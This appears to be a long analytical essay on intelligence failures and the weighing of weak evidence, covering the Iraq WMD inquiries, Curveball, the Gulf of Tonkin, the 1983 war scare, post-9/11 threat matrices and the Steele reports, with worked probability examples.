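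In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders relied heavily on personal impressions of their opponents and on behaviour that fitted their existing theories. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, which they were organised to count.

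Both kinds of evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to one. A deceptive leader may make as good an impression as a sincere one, and a frightened government may build as many tanks as an aggressive one. Yarhi-Milo's few cases can't establish how often leaders and agencies diverge in this way, and documents may leave out what persuaded someone. But her work suggests that a leader and an agency can disagree about a threat because they are looking at different evidence, even if both read it competently. Friedman cites her work in arguing that senior officials often form beliefs by intuition rather than by reading rigorous reports, which is why he thinks the biases in his surveys matter.

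### Tests of analytic techniques

Agencies have tried to improve analysts' judgment by teaching them structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. She looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of collecting support for her favourite.

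At Tarsk, the table's columns would be nerve agent and weedkiller. The sealed suits and the tankers are consistent with both, so the analyst would see from the table that her two main facts do little to distinguish them. That is useful, but the method doesn't require her to start from how common nerve agent plants are, so she could fill in the whole table correctly and still arrive at a poor probability.

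Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the technique on 50 analysts. Some had just learned it and used it on a probability problem, while others from the same intake worked on the problem without a set method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved far more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. The study used one artificial problem with a known answer, and experienced users might do better, but it gives an agency little reason to expect the technique alone to make estimates more accurate.

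There is better evidence that training in probability improves accuracy. Friedman cites one study in which six instructional videos improved intelligence analysts' accuracy and another in which forecasters who took a one-hour online course did better than those who did not.

Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide examined whether more rigorous analysis goes with more accurate forecasts. In RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), they rated 105 assessments by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces on seven of ODNI's standards, such as clear argument and proper description of sources. More rigorous assessments were more likely to predict correctly whether an event would happen, but rigour was only weakly related to the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Able trainees may both write better reports and make better forecasts, so the result can't show that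 following the standards improves accuracy. Assessments that gave a 50–50 chance were less rigorous than successful predictions, which suggests that some trainees chose 50 percent because they had not done enough work to reach a firmer judgement.

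## The inquiries into the Iraq weapons intelligence of 2002–03

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Investigators later found no significant stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Four official inquiries examined how the intelligence agencies had got this wrong. Their members could trace a claim from the informant to the leader who relied on it.

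The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (July 2004) drew on interviews with more than 200 people. Lord Butler's British review appeared the same month. The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its *Case Study* of Iraq in March 2005. Its members read the president's daily briefs, which the White House had refused to show the senators. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in 2016.

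The four inquiries agree on much, but they are not independent. The commission used the senators' and Butler's work, and Chilcot had been a member of Butler's committee, as Butler's *Opening Statement by the Chairman* (2004) records. Members of all four also knew that no weapons had been found. The senators' staff tried to disregard this until they had finished analysing the prewar material, but the experiments on hindsight suggest that such efforts achieve little. The most reliable evidence in the reports is therefore what people wrote before the war.

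### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In November 1999 an Iraqi engineer asked for asylum in Germany. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The BND shared his story with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), whose human intelligence branch circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. American officials called him Curveball. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) says that he spoke in English and Arabic, and that his words were translated into German and then back into English before American analysts read them.

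The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. The DIA's officers regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, found Curveball's information credible because it was detailed and technically feasible. But a trained engineer could invent a feasible laboratory about as easily as he could describe a real one, so those details were little evidence that his account was true. Nobody had established that he had been where he said or seen what he described.

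Doubts about him began early and mostly stayed inside the CIA.

| Date | Doubt | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The one American who met him noticed an apparent hangover, and excellent English that the Germans had said he did not speak | WINPAC analysts |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | WINPAC analysts, but nobody outside the CIA |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the laboratories took | Analysts, who suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
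| April 2002 | A second foreign service thought some of his behaviour typical of fabricators, though it believed much of his story | CIA analysts of biological weapons |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately called him crazy and possibly a fabricator, according to the CIA division chief who met him | Three CIA offices, by the division chief's account |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify his reports | CIA headquarters |

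Over the same period the official wording grew more certain. In December 2000 analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units. Three other informants seemed to support Curveball, but each had supplied only one report on the subject. One of them came to the DIA through an Iraqi exile group. The DIA announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

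In December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. Margaret Henoch, a manager in the division that dealt with the Germans, argued that his reports had improved suspiciously over time and had dwindled once he had permission to stay in Germany. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. WINPAC's analyst replied that Henoch did not know the reporting well enough to judge it. The assistant, who regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, wrote a summary the next day that played down the doubts. His reasons for trusting Curveball included that American contractors had replicated his design and that "it works". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that the contractors had built nothing and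 that only drawings existed.

It is unclear how much further the doubts went. Tyler Drumheller, the division chief, said that he told McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he warned Tenet by telephone the night before the American speech to the UN. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. Emails and memoranda from the time show that the doubts reached McLaughlin's assistant. The evidence that they went higher is mostly the recollections of these men, who each had reason to remember events in his own favour. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin heard of the doubts in some form, but found that they became less pointed as they rose through the agency and when officials wrote them down.

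The commission found no evidence that anyone warned Colin Powell, the secretary of state. Powell spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak material from his speech. A DIA official who knew about the fabricator from the exile group attended two of the meetings to prepare the speech, but did not realise that the draft used the fabricator's claim. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about an eyewitness to the mobile laboratories and said that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness's account.

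Proof that Curveball had lied came after the invasion. He had claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records the CIA obtained by January 2004 showed he had been abroad at the time. CIA officers finally questioned him that March, and in May the agency declared his reports fabricated and recalled them. It suspected that he had lied to win asylum. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that, before the recall, CIA analysts who argued that the agency should admit it had been duped lost their posts.

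Five German intelligence officials gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, saying they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with the accident he described, and the officials had an interest in blaming Washington. But if they were right, part of the claim arose in translation and retelling, as happened when an officer turned Davit's mention of suits and a fence into a report of nerve agent.

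### The 45-minute claim

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier stating that Iraq could deploy some of its chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had supplied the report behind this claim. Its chief, Sir Richard Dearlove, told the Hutton inquiry in 2003 that the claim came from an established and reliable source quoting a senior Iraqi officer. MI6 therefore knew much less about the officer than about its source.

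British intelligence officials took the report to refer to battlefield munitions, such as shells moving from a store to the troops who would fire them. The dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers told readers that British bases in Cyprus were 45 minutes from attack. The omission greatly raised the apparent stakes without changing the probability that the report was true. Shells ready in 45 minutes endanger an invading army far more than a distant country. Butler found the claim unclear and thought it should not have appeared in that form, according to PBS (2004).

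He also reported that checks after the war had raised doubts about the claim. In October 2004, 19 months after the invasion, a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Symons (2004), told Parliament that MI6 had formally withdrawn that line of reporting. It had also withdrawn an allied service's reports on Iraqi biological agent, which almost certainly came from Curveball.

### What Butler found when MI6 rechecked its sources

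British assessments relied on very few human sources. According to passages of Butler's report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, two sources supplied more than 80 percent of the human intelligence reports that shaped assessments of how Iraq deceived inspectors. Two sources also supplied about two thirds of the intelligence reports that MI6 circulated in 2002, which strongly influenced assessments of chemical and biological weapons.

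One of those two was accurate on some important subjects, but on weapons production he could only repeat what well-placed acquaintances in Baghdad told him. The other had a good record, and MI6 had corroborated his reports on other subjects. On weapons, however, he was quoting a new sub-source with links to opposition groups, as MI6 had warned its readers. Both men could deserve a high grade for reliability even though their reports on Iraq's weapons were poor evidence. Butler wrote that some reports had been given more weight "than they could reasonably bear", a phrase that a CIA journal later quoted.

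In July 2003, MI6 had also withdrawn the intelligence from another source, whose reports it had issued on 11 and 23 September 2002, just before the dossier came out. Overall, Butler concluded that the rechecking had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. The Independent reported this as meaning that the sources "proved to have been untrustworthy", which is stronger than what Butler wrote.

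### Layering

American analysts also made their evidence look stronger by basing new judgments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this layering. Its clearest example comes from the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Analysts saw a certain type of tanker truck in satellite images and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons between depots. They then inferred from these movements that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of its stockpile of up to 500 metric tons in the past year.

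If each of the three inferences had a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it was right, the chance that all three were right would be only 34 percent. A reader who saw only the last inference, with the word "probably" attached, would not know that it depended on evidence about a truck.

Layering also carried mistakes from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" toward the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a government hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A single fabricator had raised both estimates, and a reader could easily have thought that each supported the other.

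### The secret estimate and the public version

The CIA released a public version of the estimate the same month. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* describes differences the Senate committee found between the two versions.

| Subject | Secret estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Production of chemical agents | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
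| Chemical stocks | Little specific information; probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagreed | No mention of the Air Force's dissent |
| Use of biological weapons | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

The Air Force's dissent was especially important because it had the most technical responsibility for judging drones. Officials told the committee that they had removed "we assess" for style, because the paper would present the whole government's view. Neither Tenet nor the official who oversaw the estimate could say who had added the words about the homeland.

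The public version began as a separate paper, which the White House's National Security Council requested in May 2002, months before senators asked for an estimate. Officials later merged the two. The secret version was also too certain. Both versions stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons", and the estimate did not mention until page 13 that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war. Removing caveats from the public version made the problem worse, but members of Congress who read only the main judgments of the secret one were also misled.

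### Error, pressure or a reasonable mistake

Both American inquiries mainly blamed the analysts and their managers. Analysts had come to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and they explained away evidence against their view as Iraqi deception. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rockets as a cover story. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found nothing at suspected sites, many analysts thought this meant little.

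Searches that found no weapons should have made analysts less confident that Iraq was hiding them. Iraq's skill at hiding things was a good reason to lower their estimates slowly, but not to leave them unchanged. Suppose an analyst put the chance of hidden weapons at 80 percent and thought a search would miss them 60 percent of the time. One empty search should have lowered her estimate to about 71 percent, and three independent ones to about 46 percent.

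Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and the analysts told the commission that it had not. This is reasonable evidence against direct orders, but weaker evidence against the subtler influence that the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (2008). Rovner argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies instead of ignoring them because a leader committed to a controversial policy needs to sell it at home, and the apparent support of people with secret information is unusually persuasive. Such a leader may threaten or reward analysts, or may only hint at which conclusions would be welcome. An analyst who picked up such a hint might sincerely deny having been pressured.

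Rovner compares the American and British governments' handling of Iraq as one of three pairs of cases, and finds that domestic politics explains the manipulation of intelligence better than the habits of agencies or individuals do. His account fits the public documents well, since both governments overstated their evidence in published papers while trying to win support for a war. Prados, in *U.S. Intelligence and Iraq WMD*, goes further, arguing that the two governments colluded. But pressure for war cannot explain why the analysts first believed Iraq had the weapons. They had raised their estimate of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, before Bush took office, and other countries' services made the same mistake. The approaching war did affect some analysts, who told the commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had. The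 estimate did not disclose this to its readers.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that the central belief was reasonable but held with far too much certainty. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme that astonished American analysts when they discovered it after the 1991 war, and had not accounted for his old stocks. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to give the weapons up. The WMD Commission took a similar view, calling the analysts' starting hypothesis "not unreasonable" but objecting that it had "hardened into a presumption". RFE/RL reported that Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, called the assessments "unreasonable". His judgment is compatible with the commission's, because he was describing what the agencies told the president, while the commission was describing the suspicion they began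 with.

Jervis's argument explains the most, particularly about chemical and biological weapons. Even a careful analyst in 2002 would probably have written, wrongly, that Iraq was likely to have some. The actual analysts' errors explain why they wrote that Iraq had them, rather than that it was likely to. Jervis's argument is less convincing for the nuclear programme, because the agencies already had the evidence about the rockets, and the Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, disagreed about the tubes.

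### Whether better intelligence would have changed the decision

Better work would therefore have produced a less certain estimate rather than the opposite one. Whether that would have prevented the war depends on how much certainty the leaders required before acting. A president who thought a 60 percent chance of such weapons justified an invasion would still have invaded, and one who followed Cheney's rule would have invaded at one percent.

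A less certain estimate would, however, have made checking look more worthwhile. UN inspectors were already at work in Iraq. A leader who is nearly sure that weapons exist will expect to learn little from another three months of searching, but if the leader is only 60 percent sure, the results might well change the decision. Waiting would have had drawbacks too, since the troops already in the Gulf could not stay there indefinitely.

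The leaders appear not to have been waiting for the intelligence. The Bush administration was arguing publicly for action before the October estimate existed, and senators, not the administration, asked for the estimate. Tony Blair told the BBC in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam if he had known there were no weapons, though he would have needed different arguments. He was defending his record, so this is weak evidence of what he would have done in 2003. An honest account of the evidence might have had more effect on legislators and allies, who had not committed themselves to war. For example, Powell would have had no eyewitness to describe without Curveball.

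### The reforms

Several changes addressed particular failures. The DIA began attaching fabrication notices to a discredited source's reports, so that analysts no longer had to remember which ones to distrust. In September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources. ODNI's later Directives 203 and 206, on analysis and sourcing, generally required analysts to explain uncertainty and describe the quality of their sources.

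Tenet had led both the CIA and the whole intelligence community, and he told the senators that he had not known of the dispute about the tubes until September 2002, more than a year after it began. In December 2004, Congress passed a law that put a new Director of National Intelligence in charge of the community and required agencies to set up ways of challenging their own conclusions. In Britain, MI6 strengthened its checks on sources after Butler's criticisms, and the government appointed a professional head of intelligence analysis.

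The new fabrication notices would have kept the exile group's informant out of Powell's speech, but not Curveball, because no agency had formally declared him a fabricator before the war. A fuller description of Curveball might have helped more, if it had included the fact that American intelligence officers had never questioned him. The commission supported teams of official dissenters but considered them an incomplete remedy, since analysts would still have to test each piece of evidence against other explanations. It also found in 2005 that the agencies had no electronic record of which sources were used in which finished papers and briefings, so an agency that recalled an informant's reports could not easily find everyone who had relied on them.

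## Four other cases of alarm on weak reports

The Iraq intelligence had so many faults that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Four other episodes are easier to analyze because one fault stands out in each.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, in stormy weather, the Maddox and a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported another attack and fired more than 300 shells at what their crews took for enemy boats. James Stockdale, a Navy pilot who flew low over the scene for an hour and a half, saw no boats.

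Captain John Herrick, the commander on the scene, soon had doubts too. After questioning his crew, he sent a message that reached Washington at 1:27 p.m. on 4 August. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) quotes him as writing that freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might account for many of the reports, and suggesting "complete evaluation before any further action taken". In a later message, Herrick was certain that the original ambush had been real, though he could not even estimate how many boats had taken part.

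By about 2 p.m. President Lyndon Johnson had approved a retaliatory strike, but he wanted proof of the attack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, seemed to have it. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a secret study by NSA historian Robert Hanyok that the agency released in 2005, compared what officials read with what the intercepted messages contained.

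| What officials read | What the intercepts contained |
|---|---|
| North Vietnam might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night | An order to make boats ready for "military operations", which named no target and used a phrase that can also mean a voyage. Navy analysts in the Philippines thought it concerned refuelling |
| Three named boats were to take part | Later messages showing that crews were busy salvaging boats damaged on 2 August, including one of the three |
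| After the battle, North Vietnam reported that it had "sacrificed two ships" | Two separate messages that NSA had joined together. The Navy's translation had "two comrades", probably casualties of 2 August |

The timing of the third item was also wrong. The North Vietnamese had filed the message barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the shooting continued, so it could hardly have been a report on the outcome.

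Late that afternoon Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, and the heads of the armed services settled on five reasons to believe the attack had happened. Two came from this one translation. A third was the opinion of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, who said the same intercept "pins it down better than anything so far". The other two were sightings of lights on a stormy night. Because the first three all relied on one intercept, the five reasons amounted to perhaps three independent ones.

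American aircraft took off about 11 hours after the supposed battle had ended. They destroyed an oil depot and hit 33 vessels, and the North Vietnamese shot down two planes. On 7 August Congress authorised Johnson to take "all necessary measures" against attacks on American forces, which became his legal basis for a much larger war.

Hanyok's most serious charge is that the NSA used its evidence selectively. He identified 59 NSA reports and translations relevant to the supposed attack. The chronology the agency compiled that October included six of them, the only ones that could suggest North Vietnam meant to fight. The other 53 included the salvage reports and evidence that North Vietnam did not know where the destroyers were. Hanyok found no sign that the White House had ordered the omissions. He thought that NSA staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it.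 The U.S. Naval Institute's article claims that some intercepts were falsified, but Hanyok wrote that staff had taken genuine fragments out of context but fabricated nothing.

The chronology dates from October, so it cannot have influenced the strike in August. The figure of six out of 59 is good evidence about what senators received when they investigated in 1968, because NSA used the chronology to answer them. It is less clear what officials saw on the night. In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that there had been no attack but denied that anyone had withheld or skewed the evidence. He argued that NSA sent its reports to the CIA and the Pentagon as it produced them, and that even Johnson heard about the doubt over "comrades". Johnson's memoirs confirm that he heard about it.

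Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, replied that when NSA's analysts learned the suspected boats were under tow, they guessed, with no intercepted evidence, that other boats had attacked. In a summary on 6 August, NSA also claimed to "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers. Giles and Hanyok may both be partly right. Officials could have received the contrary reports along with a summary that gave them no reason to read them.

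The strongest clue was the absence of intercepted messages. During the real attack on 2 August, American listeners had picked up orders and position reports passing between the boats and their headquarters. On 4 August they picked up none. If officials had been 90 percent sure of the second attack, and a real one would have produced such messages nine times in ten, the silence should have lowered the probability to about 47 percent. Giles is correct that silence could not prove there was no attack, but it was a strong reason to wait for daylight and search for wreckage, as Herrick had proposed.

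Six weeks later the American government did exactly that. On 18 September two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but first ordered a search, which found no debris or oil. Johnson did not retaliate. In August a search would have delayed the strike by perhaps a day, and the North Vietnamese bases would still have been there. But Johnson was running for re-election against a noted hawk, so he had a political reason to act quickly.

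### Operation RYaN and the war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders worried that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. Yuri Andropov, who led the KGB and then the Soviet Union, set up Operation RYaN (the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack") to detect preparations for one. Moscow gave its intelligence officers abroad lists of signs to look for, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs even when they did not believe in the danger, because Moscow had demanded them.

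Reports produced this way are almost worthless as evidence, even if every one is accurate, because civil servants also work late for ordinary reasons, such as preparing a budget. If an officer would report lights on late in government offices in 95 percent of months when an attack was coming and in 90 percent of months when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio of his report is about 1.06. Ten such reports, even if independent, would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 1.7. But an official in Moscow who read ten worrying cables from ten capitals might easily have concluded that an attack was being planned.

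The KGB also used a computer model that combined 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including signs reported by agents. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model put Soviet power at only 45 percent of American power by 1984. The figure's precision probably made it look more trustworthy than the observations behind it.

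In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. It ended a larger set of manoeuvres that had included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union and its allies responded with more than 36 intelligence flights, grounded most other aircraft for a week and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would fire them.

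Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, saw evidence of an unusual Soviet alert and decided not to raise the alert level of Western forces in response. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

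The board was a little hard on Perroots. He did know that NATO was not about to attack, so a defensive alert was a plausible explanation for what he saw. If it was right, matching the alert would have increased the danger by giving Soviet leaders the best evidence yet for their fears. If it was wrong and a Soviet attack was coming, NATO would have lost some of its warning time by waiting, which could have been disastrous.

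How close the two sides came to war remains disputed. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and concluded that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger". But in December 1983, CIA analysts had written in a paper since published by the National Security Archive that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. An American estimate in 1984 reached the same conclusion, and the board later criticised that estimate as overconfident.

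The board might never have looked at the question without Perroots. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”*, he wrote to senior intelligence officials in January 1989, just before he retired, to complain that they had never taken the scare seriously enough.

The historian Simon Miles challenged the board's view in 2020. Using the archives of the Soviet Union and its former allies, he argued that RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not believe an attack was imminent. The board could see from American files what Soviet forces did, but it had to infer what their leaders believed. Miles could read what communist officials wrote to one another, although many of the most important Soviet military records remain closed. There is strong evidence that some Soviet forces raised their readiness, but much weaker evidence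 that anyone in Moscow was close to ordering a strike, since a government may load weapons as a precaution.

### Threat lists after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House received a "threat matrix" every morning, a list of every threat the agencies had picked up in the previous 24 hours. It could run to dozens of pages. Jack Goldsmith, who in 2003 and 2004 led the Justice Department office that tells a president what the law allows, wrote in his book *The Terror Presidency* that it was hard to overstate the impact of these "incessant waves of threat reports" on the people who read them. HuffPost's *A Review of Jack Goldsmith's The Terror Presidency* quotes the passage.

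Goldsmith experienced the effect himself. When he said in 2004 that the law did not permit a certain counterterrorism measure, David Addington, the vice president's lawyer, told him that the blood of a hundred thousand people would be on his hands after the next attack. According to Just Security's *Jack Goldsmith*, Goldsmith believed fear of another attack helped push the White House towards its aggressive, go-it-alone approach. He was a participant who had lost patience with some of his colleagues, and nobody could test his claim by withholding the list from some officials. But his account is plausible, because such a list can be frightening even if almost everything on it is false.

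If a list contains 100 independent threats, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is nearly 10 percent. A reader has good reason to worry about the list as a whole, but no single entry deserves much action, and the reader can't tell from the list where to start. If an analyst can then show that five of the entries each have a 2 percent chance of being real and the other 95 have practically none, the expected number of real threats is the same, but investigators can quickly look into all five. Cheney's one percent doctrine would require the White House to treat all five as certainties.

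A daily list can also repeat an old rumour, which a tired official may mistake for corroboration.

In December 2003 Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, raised the public alert level from yellow to orange and said that "credible sources" suggested attacks around the holidays. Airlines cancelled almost 30 international flights. Eighteen months later, senior officials told NBC News that the main reason for the alert had been a CIA analysis that was "all wrong" (*Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*). CIA analysts had thought that al-Qaida was hiding messages in the moving headlines at the bottom of the screen on Al Jazeera, the Arabic news channel. The supposed messages gave dates, flight numbers and map coordinates. Younge reported in *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera 'terror messages'* that the targets included the White House and Tappahannock, a Virginia town of 2,000 people.

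The journalist Aram Roston later identified the source of the messages as Dennis Montgomery, who ran a small software company in Nevada and said he could decode them, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Man Who Conned the Pentagon* (2009). Few officials knew where the information had come from. PBS, citing James Risen, another journalist who investigated the affair, reports that the White House at one point considered ordering an airliner shot down over the Atlantic. After the cancellations, French officials demanded access to Montgomery's software and gave it to their own engineers, who found that the broadcast picture had too few pixels to hold the messages and concluded that his claims were a hoax.

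Montgomery denied any fraud and sued Risen for defamation. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2016, after Montgomery failed to produce the software that would have shown whether his method worked. That failure doesn't prove he knew his claims were false, but the engineers' finding counts against the claims whether or not he believed them.

Cancelling 30 flights was arguably defensible for officials who thought they had real flight numbers. Cancelling a flight does far less harm than losing everyone on board, so the threshold for acting was low. Their larger mistake was skipping a test that engineers could have run without secret knowledge of al-Qaida. If the CIA had run Montgomery's software on old broadcasts, or on another channel's headlines, and found messages there too, it would have learned that the method produced alarms whether or not al-Qaida had sent anything.

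### The Steele reports, 2016–17

Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, compiled reports in 2016 on Donald Trump's alleged ties to Russia. A research firm had hired him, and Democrats were paying for the work. Steele got most of his material from one source, who had collected it from his own acquaintances. By the time the FBI read a claim, it had usually passed through at least three people, and the FBI had spoken to only the last of them.

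The FBI opened an investigation into links between Trump's campaign and Russia in July 2016. Its investigators received Steele's reports in September, and about a month later used them in asking a secret court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the campaign. The court granted permission, then renewed it three times in 2017.

The judges learned that whoever had hired Steele was probably looking for material to discredit Trump's campaign. They also read that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", which overstated his record. The applications also cited a news article that appeared to support Steele. Steele had briefed its author, so this was circular reporting, but the judges had no way to detect it.

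In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported that the FBI had an adequate reason, independent of Steele's reports, to open the investigation. He found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced that decision. But he also found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to monitor Page. The worst concerned Steele's main source, whom the FBI interviewed in January 2017. The source said that he had passed on rumour and bar talk, and that Steele had made some of it sound firmer than it was. The FBI still renewed the surveillance, without telling the court what the source had said.

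American officers could not interview Curveball until after the war. The FBI interviewed Steele's source within three months of the first application, and his answers should have changed the later applications. The Justice Department eventually conceded that the last two had lacked a sufficient legal basis. Prosecutors never charged Page with a crime.

Steele's reports also ended up in a much more careful document, the assessment of Russia's interference in the election that President Obama requested from the intelligence agencies in December 2016. The agencies judged that President Vladimir Putin had wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he had also "aspired" to help Trump win. They finished the secret version on 30 December and published a shorter one in January 2017.

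The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes how Steele's material got into the assessment. The CIA staff writing the assessment first heard of the material on 20 December, when FBI leaders made its inclusion a condition of taking part. Senior CIA managers objected strongly, and the head of analysis warned that including it put "the credibility of the entire paper" at risk. John Brennan, the agency's director, overruled them. The agency heads settled on a two-page summary in an annex, with a note that nobody had used the material to reach the paper's conclusions. But a reference to the annex appeared in the main text as the fourth point supporting the judgment that Putin had aspired to help Trump.

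The bipartisan Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had taken a more favourable view in 2020. It found the assessment coherent and well supported, and concluded that the analysts had not relied on Steele for any of their judgments. The dates in the CIA's own review support that conclusion, since the analysts had circulated a draft containing the "aspired" judgment and discussed it line by line on 19 December, a day before they heard of Steele's reports. But the reference to those reports in the main text could still have misled readers of the finished paper. More than 200 officials saw the most secret version, and some of them may well have taken Steele's reports as a fourth reason for the judgment, in addition to the three the analysts had used.

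The CIA's reviewers were also less critical than the publicity about their work suggested. They praised much of the assessment, which cited 173 intelligence reports and 74 public sources, and called it defensible overall. They objected to the "aspired" judgment mainly because the CIA and FBI had expressed high confidence in it based on essentially one secret report, part of which, a senior CIA officer said, "five people read five ways". The reviewers thought NSA's moderate confidence was more appropriate. They also found that the assessment left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

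John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, ordered the review, and no other agency took part. He had an interest in discrediting the judgment, and according to Stars and Stripes (2025) he had once released intelligence about Democrats while acknowledging that it might not be true. Brian Taylor, a political scientist quoted in Maxwell School's *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia’s Support* (2025), pointed out that the review did not address the underlying evidence of Russian interference. This limits what the review can conclude, but its account of the annex rests largely on emails from the time, which are harder to dismiss than recollections. The public could not read the annex until Senator Chuck Grassley released it in August 2025, five years after Ratcliffe had declassified it for him, as emptywheel's *Old Man Transparency Chuck Grassley Confesses He Covered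 Up the ICA Annex* (2025) complained.

### Selection, demand, volume and unchecked chains

In all four cases a reader could have discovered the problem by asking how the reports had reached the desk.

| Case | Main fault | A question that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin | Selection | What else did we intercept that night, and what didn't we hear? |
| Operation RYaN | Demand | How many of these signs do officers report in a quiet month? |
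| Threat lists | Volume | Which entries are new, and which five matter most? |
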